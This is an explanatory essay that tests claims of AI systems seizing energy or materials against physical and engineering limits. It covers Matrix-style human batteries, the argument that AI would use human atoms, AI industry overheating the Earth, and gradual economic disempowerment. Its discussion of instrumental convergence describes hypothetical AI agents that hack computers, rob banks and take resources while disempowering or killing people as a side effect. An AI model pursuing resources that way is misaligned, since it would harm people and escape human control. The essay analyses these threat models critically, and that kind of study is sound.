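# Physical and engineering limits on AI systems taking energy or materials from people or the environment

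## What is claimed and how a claim can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips in data centres, the power stations that feed them, and the mines and factories that supply both. Some people warn that future AI systems, acting outside human control, might take energy or raw materials from people, other living things or the planet. These warnings range from a film plot to the arguments of researchers who expect human extinction. Physics and engineering limit how much energy a source yields, what materials a machine can be made from, how fast factories can multiply and how much heat a planet can shed, so the claims can be partly tested. These limits affect what an AI system would gain from taking energy or materials, but they don't determine what it would try to do.

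### Four claims

Popular discussion tends to mix four separate claims. The first is that machines would keep people as a power source. The second is that they would use human bodies, or the whole biosphere, as raw material. The third is that people would die as a side effect, because machines would take the land and sunlight or release more heat than the air can carry away. The fourth is that people would lose a competition for resources.

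The claim that machines could use people as a power source comes from *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis' 1999 science fiction film. In the film, Morpheus explains that machines grow people in "endless fields" and combine their bioelectricity and body heat with "a form of fusion". Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, transcribes the speech and agrees with many viewers that the idea makes no sense as engineering. He also reports a persistent rumour that the film-makers first meant people to serve as computer processors, until an executive decided audiences would find this too hard to follow.

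The best-known wording of the raw-material claim comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things, including copies of itself, atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It would neither hate nor love you, he writes, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Fifteen years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had looked forward to much the same outcome. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993), machines work on an ever finer scale until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought".

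The side-effect claim is the main one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and turn the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans, whose forest people clear because they want the land, without ill will towards the apes. The book's fictional ending, retold in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, does not depend on human bodies being useful. Fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant.

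The competition claim is that AI systems could take resources from people without being hostile or even unified. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that about 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, which is why most people have money to spend. If AI does the work instead, people lose that income. AI systems may then outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy looks rich. Moravec described a more extreme scenario, recorded by Elon University, in which a bankrupt company abandons its self-copying robots in space, where competition drives their evolution without supervision.

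Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms has made two of these claims harder to tell apart. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, reads it as a remark about byproducts and compares people with mammoths and moas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes it in a 2025 introduction to its views under the label "resource extraction", alongside air, sunlight, water and food, and treats the heat and waste of runaway construction as a separate danger. The difference matters for calculations because all human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, a tiny fraction of the mass of the Earth's crust, whereas sunlight and heat involve quantities on the scale of the whole planet.

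The claims have to be tested separately, so showing that *The Matrix* makes no sense is not evidence against the 2025 book. People are worth keeping as a power source only if their bodies return more usable energy than the machines spend on feeding them. They are worth using as raw material only if extracting atoms from them takes fewer resources than extracting atoms from rock, air or scrap. The side-effect claim does not require people to be useful to machines, but it does require a machine industry big enough to crowd out or overheat everything else. Competition can begin at a far smaller scale, since it takes only a scarce resource and a richer bidder.

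### Why an AI might seek resources

The usual argument is that an AI would seek resources because they make almost any goal easier to reach. None of the three serious claims assumes that anyone would build an AI to want land or metal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to get resources before anyone else does, and Omohundro expects such systems to try to make full use of every joule and atom.

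The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent gathers. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck that it has made 32. Bostrom specifies that the agent does this only while more checking has no relevant downside and nothing else it could do has a higher expected value.

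An AI whose goal concerned only software would still need energy and materials, because computation requires chips, electricity and cooling. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the book's website, compares this to humans, who have no instinctive interest in what lies a hundred metres underground but dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that the argument connects only weakly: that resources would help an agent, that the agent will pursue them, and that it will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's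 chess robot robs the bank because it cares only about chess. Most of the disagreement is about which of the two a future AI would resemble.

Thorstad offers some evidence that an AI would resemble him. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because Soares notes that chatbots also give the right answer when asked how to treat a user with symptoms of psychosis, but have sometimes done the opposite in actual conversations with such users. Thorstad's logical point does not depend on the experiment. The fact that resources are useful does not by itself show that an AI would take them regardless of the consequences.

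The physical checks do not depend on whether a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would want resources. They assume that it would and test what could follow. The theory that predicts this want also makes some scenarios less likely, because a system that keeps track of energy will not choose a source that uses more than it supplies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point. In *Its Favorite Things*, another page on the book's website, they say that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, but they do not find this reassuring.

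### Energy, power and growth

Energy is the capacity to do work or give heat, measured in joules. Power is energy per second, measured in watts. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules, and a 100-watt bulb uses the same amount in an hour.

Morpheus's speech is unclear because it ignores this distinction. He says the human body generates more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery, but volts measure neither energy nor power. He also says it produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat, but not over what period. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is a unit of energy equal to about 1,055 joules, so 25,000 BTUs would average about 305 watts over a day or 7,300 watts over an hour, which is more than three such kettles use. Wheeler quotes a more careful estimate by the writer Kevin Carr of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day for a waking person, which is 73 to 122 watts.

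The first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed, so a person cannot give off more energy than they eat for long. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories (8.4 million joules) a day and keeps a steady weight gives off the same amount, nearly all of it as heat, at an average of 97 watts.

Under the second law, heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones. Hot coffee cools to the temperature of the room and never reheats itself from the room's warmth. An engine can therefore turn only part of a flow of heat into work, and a smaller temperature difference makes that part smaller. The maximum fraction is 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>, with both temperatures in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). For steam at 550 °C and a river at 20 °C, it is 64 per cent. Body heat is a poor fuel because skin is only a little warmer than the air around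 it. The second law also means that nearly all the energy any machine uses ends up as heat in its surroundings.

Efficiency is the share of the input energy that is converted into a useful form. A filament bulb converts a few per cent of its electricity into visible light, while an LED converts a third or more. Efficiencies multiply across a chain of steps, so three steps at 50 per cent each deliver an eighth of the original energy.

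Doubling time is how long a growing stock takes to become twice as large, and it equals about 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. Savings that grow at 7 per cent a year double in about ten years. Ten doublings multiply a stock by roughly a thousand, and twenty by roughly a million, so small differences in doubling time matter a lot in these arguments.

Four figures give a sense of scale.

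| Quantity | Power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A resting person | about 100 W | Carr's range of 73 to 122 W, in Wheeler; a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day gives 97 W |
| A large power plant | about 1 GW (a billion watts) | Typical electrical output of one big nuclear reactor |
| World energy use | about 20 TW (20 trillion watts) | Roughly 630 billion billion joules a year, divided by 31.6 million seconds |
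| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 170,000 TW | 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, times the area of the Earth's disc |

The steps between them are very unequal. Eight billion people give off about 0.8 TW, some 4 per cent of what their industry already uses, while sunlight is 8,500 times industry's consumption. That consumption would have to double thirteen times to match sunlight, which would take about 300 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or thirteen years if it doubled every year.

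### The checks

A reader who meets a claim of this kind can put seven questions to it.

- How much power and material would the machines need? A few gigawatts are a matter for the electricity grid. At thousands of terawatts, the sunlight that falls on farmland is at stake.
- Does the source give a net gain? What counts is net energy, the energy delivered minus the energy spent to obtain it.
- Is the matter suitable? Bodies are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, while power lines need copper or aluminium and chips need very pure silicon.
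- How fast could the machines multiply? The answer depends on how long a set of factories, robots and power plants takes to produce a second set.
- Whose help would they need? At present people dig the ore, run the chip plants and repair the power lines, and an AI that lost them too early would lose its own supplies.
- Where does the heat go? It has to leave the planet as radiation, and the ground and air warm up until it does.
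- What would it cost the AI to leave people alone? If the cost is a sliver of the available resources, a weak motive for sparing them might be enough.

Not every question applies to every claim. The claim that AI would use people as batteries is hardest to defend on net energy gain. Speed and heat matter most for the side-effect claim. How much an AI system would lose by holding back matters for all three serious claims.

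### Impossible, too slow, or not worthwhile

A claim about these scenarios can fail in three ways, which most disputes confuse. The action it describes may break a physical law, in which case no amount of intelligence makes it possible. The action may be physically possible but take longer than the scenario allows. Or a machine could do it but would gain more by doing something else.

Two of these verdicts can apply to human power, depending on the exact claim. People fed by machines cannot return more energy than their food contains, so they cannot be a net source of energy. Drawing some electricity from a warm body is possible, and Wheeler mentions a device from the University of Colorado Boulder that does it on a scale suited to a watch. Running a civilisation this way would be a poor use of resources, though not impossible.

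Whether a process is too slow to be a threat depends on the time allowed. MIRI writes that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". If this meant raising industrial power use from 20 TW to the level of incoming sunlight in half a year, power use would have to double thirteen times, or once every two weeks. Dangerous warming would set in well before that level, so fewer doublings would be needed, but starting from one hidden workshop instead of all of world industry would add many more. Showing that doubling every two weeks is unrealistic would refute the claim about months, but not the same scenario over thirty years.

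"Not worthwhile" is the hardest verdict to pin down, because it depends on the machines' goals and their alternatives. Wheeler's own defence of *The Matrix* relies on this. He proposes that machine law requires everything to have a purpose or be deleted, and that some machines did not want to exterminate humanity, so they gave people a job as batteries. In his account, fusion could have supplied the power, and the human fields were a political compromise. This is a fan theory, but its reasoning is sound, because an arrangement that is hopeless as engineering can still make sense for another reason. The verdict also depends on goals in the case of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which stops gathering resources only when gathering more would set back its goal.

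The verdict also does not mean that people would be safe. MIRI gives the example of horses. Once cars did the work better, horses were no longer worth keeping for transport, and their owners sent the surplus to the glue factory.

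## How much power AI uses and how much it could need

AI uses a lot of electricity for a young industry, but far less than the planet-wide scenarios would require. The best global figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 485 billion kilowatt-hours. That is an average of 55 GW, the output of about 55 large power plants. Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity that year, based on the total of 28,200 TWh given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

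AI's share of this is harder to measure because most statistics don't count it separately. One way is to count only servers with accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which used about 15 per cent of data centre electricity in 2024, according to an IEA estimate in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Another is to count whole sites built mainly for AI, including their cooling, which IEA (2026) expects to use around 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times as much as in 2025. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or 17 GW on average, which is half a per cent of the world's electricity and less than a thousandth of the 20 TW that people use in all forms of energy.

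Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50 per cent more, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that US data centres increased their electricity use from 76 TWh in 2018 to more than 200 TWh in 2025, or from 1.9 to 4.8 per cent of national demand. The load is concentrated in a few places. Data centres use 25 per cent of the electricity supply in Virginia and about 20 per cent in Ireland, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

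In its latest forecast, from November 2026, the IEA forecast that data centres would use 1,000 TWh by 2030, slightly more than the 950 TWh it expected in April. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites. Their combined capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW once the sites are complete. Capacity is the most power a site can draw, so average use is lower.

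AI's power use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But more people use AI, and newer uses such as video generation and multi-step work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

### What slows supply

Waiting for equipment and for permission to connect to the grid currently slows builders more than a lack of money does. The transmission figure below is from the IEA's first report on AI, in April 2025, and the others are from its 2026 update.

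| What builders need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | as long as 5 to 10 years in many places |
| A new transmission line | 4 to 8 years in advanced economies |
| A new chip factory | about 2 years |

By December 2024, large customers, mostly data centres, had asked to connect 63 GW of demand to Texas's main grid. By January 2026 the requests totalled over 230 GW, while the highest demand that grid had ever met was 85 GW. Developers will drop many of these projects. Some try to avoid the queue by burning gas on site, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. They also have to wait for gas turbines.

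Memory is a bottleneck for AI chips. AI accelerators need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts cited by the IEA think current production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Chip factories also need helium for cooling, and it has no substitute in making the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants.

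These delays rule out sudden jumps, but we can infer little from them about the long run. The IEA's forecast for AI-focused sites implies growth of about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, AI would use as much energy as the whole world does now in about 32 years, or in about 17 years at the 2025 growth rate of 50 per cent. Both figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts, and the industry might grow at a very different speed if robots built the transformers and chip plants.

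### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer identified the minimum energy physically needed to erase information, a step in ordinary computing. A simple derivation uses a box that holds a single gas molecule. The molecule stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half of the box and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started.

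They can do this by removing the partition between the halves and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. A single molecule in a volume *V* at temperature *T* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work of pushing against this pressure while the volume shrinks from *V* to *V*/2 gives

*W* = *kT* ln(*V* ÷ *V*/2) = *kT* ln 2.

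The molecule's temperature has not changed, so its energy is the same as before and all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat. The Landauer limit, *kT* ln 2, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins (27 °C).

The result holds for any device, not only the box. A device that turns two equally likely states into one lowers its own entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so the device must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Cooling a computer lowers this limit but saves no energy overall on Earth, because even a perfect refrigerator uses all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

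### How far today's chips are from the limit

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate, in four steps, that today's chips are several million times less efficient than the limit would allow. They describe their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research group Forethought, as a rough note.

1. At the Landauer limit, one joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
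2. A basic arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per operation.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Current chips manage about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or about 6.5 factors of ten.

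The second step is the weakest. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has hundreds of logic gates, many of which discard information. Getting down to 10 erasures would take a circuit that kept nearly all its intermediate results and then undid them. If an operation erased 1,000 bits, the possible improvement would shrink to 4.5 factors of ten, or about 30,000-fold. The estimate also leaves out the energy chips use to move data along wires, which is much of their total. Still, a 30,000-fold gap is large enough that the conclusion that chips are nowhere near the limit is safe.

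It is unclear whether engineers can get close to the limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current chip technology has room for a 200-fold improvement. The remaining improvement, roughly 10,000-fold, would need a different technology.

In the same note, Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and suggest that it could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. The IEA's figures for 2025 already imply a share of about half a per cent, so reaching that range would take roughly a 20- to 60-fold rise. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. If AI used 10 to 30 per cent of that supply, it would run on 6,000 to 18,000 TW, and its waste heat would be a serious problem in itself.

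### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that never lost any could in principle use less energy. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Engineers can make such a gate reversible by having it output its inputs along with the answer.

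The extra data would soon fill the memory, and erasing it would use the energy that the design was meant to save. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to avoid this in 1973. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing any data.

The remaining loss is a kind of electrical friction, which falls as the machine slows down. In the simplest designs, running ten times slower cuts the loss per operation about tenfold but requires ten times as many chips to do the same work per second. Today the extra hardware would cost more than the energy saved. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt, or at least 8,000 dollars a year over an assumed five-year life. A kilowatt of electricity costs about 700 dollars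 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Slower chips would make sense for an industry that had plenty of hardware but was short of energy or ways to get rid of heat, so reversible computing matters more for the distant scenarios than for the next decade.

### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Some researchers have argued that AI would run out of energy long before it became dangerous. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) makes this argument most clearly, and concludes that superintelligence is highly unlikely on foreseeable computer hardware.

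Stiefel and Coggan assume that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing a comparable amount of equally complex computation, and they explicitly reject shortcuts through clever programming. They estimate the power this would take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate. Scaled up, the 100 million neurons of a mouse brain would need 2.7 megawatts. A human brain, with a thousand times as many neurons, would need 2.7 gigawatts, compared with about 12 watts for a real one.

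The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, so they multiply by 30,000 to correct for this and conclude that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times more efficient than computers. They assume that a superintelligence must outperform humans by a factor of three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Outperforming one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 970 TW, nearly 50 times the world's energy use. Outperforming all eight billion people together would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

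Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 225 million, not the 900 million stated in the paper. Correcting this lowers the figure for one person to about 240 TW, which is still far too much.

Stiefel and Coggan's own numbers contradict their claim that "any reasonable set of assumptions" puts the requirement far beyond a large industrial country, which is a more serious problem than the arithmetic error. They allow that a machine that reproduced what neurons do, without the biological detail, might be a thousand times more efficient, but they say this would not solve the problem. For a single brain, it nearly would. A thousandth of 970 TW is 0.97 TW, or 0.24 TW with the arithmetic corrected, and both are below the 1.2 TW of generating capacity they give for the United States.

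The deeper problem is the premise, because the energy needed to simulate a thing is a poor guide to the energy needed to do what it does. A program that tracked every transistor in a pocket calculator would need a much more powerful computer than the calculator, and the electricity it used would not show how much is needed to add two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan answer that the same amount of computation has to happen in any case, but that is the point they needed to prove. They also hold computer efficiency at its 2023 level, although their argument is meant to cover the foreseeable future.

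The paper is now out of date. It dismissed the text-writing programs of its day as recombining their training data, and it judged that building a footpath took more computation than any advanced AI system could perform. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. All the AI-focused data centres in the world averaged about 17 GW in 2025, less than a fifty-thousandth of the power the paper said would be needed for one machine three times as capable as one person. This shows that much difficult intellectual work doesn't need anything like a simulated brain. It doesn't prove that a superintelligence in the paper's sense is possible, since that would have to surpass people at everything, including building footpaths.

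### How many AI workers a gigawatt could run

A more useful estimate starts with the computation needed by an AI worker, a system that does the desk work of one person. Nobody knows this number well. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If an AI worker needs the same and its hardware performs 10¹³ operations per joule, it draws 100 watts, so 1 GW would run ten million of them.

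The answer moves in direct proportion to the assumption, as the table shows for needs a hundred times smaller and larger.

| Operations per second per worker | Power per worker | Workers per gigawatt | Power for 8 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1 W | 1 billion | 8 GW |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 W | 10 million | 800 GW |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 kW | 100,000 | 80 TW |

In the first row, an AI workforce as large as humanity would need less power than AI data centres already use. In the middle row, it would need a quarter of the world's present electricity. In the last, it would need four times the world's total energy use, and building it would require transforming the planet's energy supply.

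The IEA's figures allow a rough check on the middle row. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or at most 0.8 watt-hours each, assuming five trillion searches a year. An agent's task that used a thousand times as much would take 0.8 kilowatt-hours. If that task replaced an eight-hour working day, its average power over those eight hours would be 100 watts. This matches the row partly by luck, because agents' tasks vary enormously in both energy use and value.

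Real data centres would also run fewer workers per gigawatt than the table shows, because cooling takes power and chips are often idle until data reaches them. If only a tenth of the rated computation were useful, each worker in the middle row would draw a kilowatt, and a gigawatt would run one million. The 200-fold improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI thinks possible with current technology would more than make up for this loss.

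All these figures cover only computation. An AI industry that mined its own ore and smelted its own metal would need energy for that too, and more efficient chips would not reduce the energy needed to melt the metal.

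## Living bodies as a source of power

In *The Matrix*, the machines use human bodies for power after a war darkens the sky and cuts off their sunlight. Morpheus mentions bioelectricity and body heat, and *The Animatrix*, a companion set of short films, adds movement. The energy for all three comes from the food a person eats, so adding them together would count the same energy more than once. Nerve and muscle cells use energy from food to hold about 0.07 volts across their outer membranes, and the energy of the tiny currents that flow when they fire becomes heat inside the body.

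The film's figure for that heat, 25,000 BTUs, is too high for someone asleep in a pod. Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, estimates that a resting person of 185 pounds (84 kilograms) uses about 1,350 kilocalories a day. That is 65 watts, or 5,400 BTUs a day, so the person would take nearly five days to give off 25,000. To do it in one day, they would have to burn about 6,300 kilocalories, as a professional cyclist might on a hard mountain stage. Assuming 97 watts per person, the output of someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, therefore overstates the heat available to the machines.

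### From sunlight to electricity

The heart, the brain and everything else that keeps a body alive turn calories into heat, which leaves through the skin and breath. In principle, the machines could collect all of this heat, so Ward isn't quite right to argue that those calories are lost to them. The big loss comes in turning the heat into electricity.

The second law sets the size of this loss. When heat *Q* leaves a body at temperature *T*<sub>body</sub>, it carries entropy of *Q*/*T*<sub>body</sub>. Electricity carries no entropy, so a generator has to pass at least the same amount of entropy on to the air. That takes waste heat of at least *Q* × *T*<sub>air</sub>/*T*<sub>body</sub>, and only the remainder can become electrical work:

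*W* ≤ *Q*(1 − *T*<sub>air</sub>/*T*<sub>body</sub>) = *Q*(1 − 293/310) = 0.055 *Q*.

In a room at 20 °C, at most 5.5 per cent of the heat from a body at 37 °C can be converted to electricity (the Carnot limit), so a person's 97 watts of heat could yield at most 5.3 watts. Skin is usually nearer 33 °C, which lowers the limit to about 4 per cent.

Real devices produce much less power. A thermoelectric generator is a solid strip that produces a voltage when one side is warmer than the other. Worn on the skin in an ordinary room, it typically generates a few tens of microwatts (millionths of a watt) per square centimetre. Most of the temperature difference lies across the skin and the still air next to it, leaving only a degree or two across the strip. At 30 microwatts per square centimetre, a suit covering the whole body would produce about half a watt.

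The table follows the energy from a field to the generator. It assumes a plot of 200 square metres that receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and yields about as much per square metre as a good American maize field.

| Stage | Share passed on | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the plot | | 40,000 W |
| Whole crop | 0.5% | 200 W |
| Edible part | 50% | 100 W |
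| Body heat | 97% | 97 W |
| Electricity at the Carnot limit | 5.5% | 5.3 W |
| Electricity with present wearable devices | 0.5% (in place of 5.5%) | 0.5 W |

Solar panels on the same plot would average 4,000 watts if they converted 20 per cent of the light and covered half the ground, leaving room between the rows. That is about 750 times the Carnot limit for the person and 8,000 times what present devices could collect. If an operator had only the crop, burning it in a power station that turned 35 per cent of the food's energy into electricity would yield 35 watts, over six times the most that body heat could give.

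Muscles are a better source of power than skin. Wheeler puts the body's efficiency at about 25 per cent, which is roughly right for muscular work. Muscles can exceed the 5.5 per cent limit because they turn chemical energy directly into movement without first turning it into heat. In 2008, Canadian engineers tested a knee brace that generated about 5 watts from a walking person's legs. The people in the film lie still, but someone who pedalled a generator at 100 watts for eight hours a day would average 33 watts over the whole day and need about 17 million joules of food, twice the usual amount. The machines would recover about 17 per cent of the food's energy, half of what they would get from the power station.

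### The whole population

Eight billion people give off about 0.78 TW of heat. At the Carnot limit, this would yield 43 GW of electricity, less than the 55 GW that the world's data centres used on average in 2025. With present wearable devices, it would yield 4 GW, about a quarter of what AI-focused data centres used.

Growing the food at the maize field's yield would take 1.6 million square kilometres, about the area of Iran. Solar panels covering half of that land would generate an average of 32 TW, more than the world's present energy use of 20 TW.

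AI systems would also produce plenty of waste heat themselves. Data centres often give off heat close to skin temperature or a little above it, and their operators release most of it into the air because they could convert so little of it back into electricity.

### Fusion and brains

The film's machines also have fusion, as its defenders often point out, but this makes the human contribution harder to justify. Suppose fusion plants supplied electricity and the machines could turn it into food with no losses. Feeding eight billion people would take 0.78 TW, and their body heat would return at most 0.04 TW. The fusion plants would have to make up the difference, so the machines would have more power without the people. Burning the food would not help either, since it would return less electricity than the machines had used to make it.

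The version in which brains serve as processors is more reasonable. Ward estimates that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or roughly 20 of its 97 watts. If a person's thinking amounts to 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, today's chips would need 100 watts to match it. The brain would then be five times as efficient as the chips, but it needs a body, which brings the total back to about 100 watts.

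The two options differ more clearly in how much land they need. A 200-square-metre plot could feed one person, while panels on it could power 40 AI workers at 100 watts each. This result depends on how much computation human thinking is assumed to take. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, one AI worker would draw 10,000 watts and need two and a half such plots, so the person would be the better choice. A 200-fold improvement in chip efficiency, which Epoch AI thinks current technology allows, would cut the draw to 50 watts and make the AI worker the better choice again.

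Brains have other drawbacks as processors. Each takes about two decades to mature, nobody knows how to load a program into one, and the machines in the film must also compute a simulated world to keep people occupied. These drawbacks don't make the idea physically impossible, but it would make sense only for machines that could build bodies and virtual worlds and yet couldn't build good chips, an odd combination of abilities.

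### Burning bodies once

A machine could also burn people as fuel instead of using them as generators. A 70-kilogram adult contains about 14 kilograms of fat, at 39 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, and 11 kilograms of protein, at 24 MJ per kilogram. Together these hold about 800 MJ. Evaporating the body's water, about 42 kilograms, takes about 100 MJ, which leaves about 700 MJ of useful heat.

For eight billion people, this comes to 5.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to cover the world's energy use for about three days. The true figure is lower because many people are children. Burning about 230 million tonnes of coal releases the same heat, and the world's mines produce that much in nine or ten days.

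This fuel would last longer for a small user. If power stations turned 30 per cent of its heat into electricity, it would run all of 2025's AI-focused data centres for about three years. That is not negligible, but the supply could not be renewed at a useful rate. A child eats about 46 GJ of food before the age of 18, by which time their body contains 0.7 GJ. Raising people for fuel would therefore return 1.5 per cent of the energy in their food, compared with about 90 per cent of the energy put into a lithium battery.

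By the same figures, the dead could not provide enough food for the living, as the machines' method in the film would require. In a passage quoted in *Using humans as batteries*, a forum thread started by a user called tragedienne, Morpheus says the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. One body would feed a resting person for about four months, so that person would need about 200 bodies over a 70-year life but would leave only one at death.

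Burning biomass for power is an ordinary industry. The Drax power station in northern England can generate 2.6 GW from wood pellets, more than half of what all of humanity could supply from body heat with present wearable devices. Pellets hold about 17 million joules per kilogram, against 10 million for a human body, and they arrive dry. Trees also grow without anyone feeding them, and they can't flee or resist. A machine that used biomass for energy would therefore have good reasons to take forests and crops first. People who depended on those forests and crops could still suffer from the loss of food and land.

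### Robots that digest their fuel

Engineers have built several small robots that get energy from living or recently living matter. They take only energy from it, unlike robots that absorb parts of other robots, or the imagined nanomachines that would turn biomass into copies of themselves. MIT Technology Review (2001) described one of the first, Gastronome, a metre-long machine on 12 wheels from the University of South Florida. It ran on sugar, which bacteria broke down to charge its battery.

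SlugBot, a robot from a laboratory in Bristol, was meant to hunt slugs for energy. The Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* explains that the team chose slugs because they are slow, soft and plentiful, with up to 200 per square metre in fields of winter wheat. The robot searched the ground with a 1.5-metre arm and a camera under red light, which makes slugs look bright and plants dark. Stones also look bright, so the software picked out long, narrow shapes. A digester would be too heavy to carry across soft soil, so the robot was to bring the slugs to a fixed station. Microbes there would turn them into gas for a fuel cell, which would recharge the robot's battery.

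By May 2001, the SlugBot prototype could find and "almost collect" slugs in laboratory tests with a plastic slug. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* gives a more favorable account of its hunting but reports that the planned power system could never have produced enough energy for the robot to work alone. SlugBot failed because moving an arm and a vehicle around a field takes more energy than a few slugs provide.

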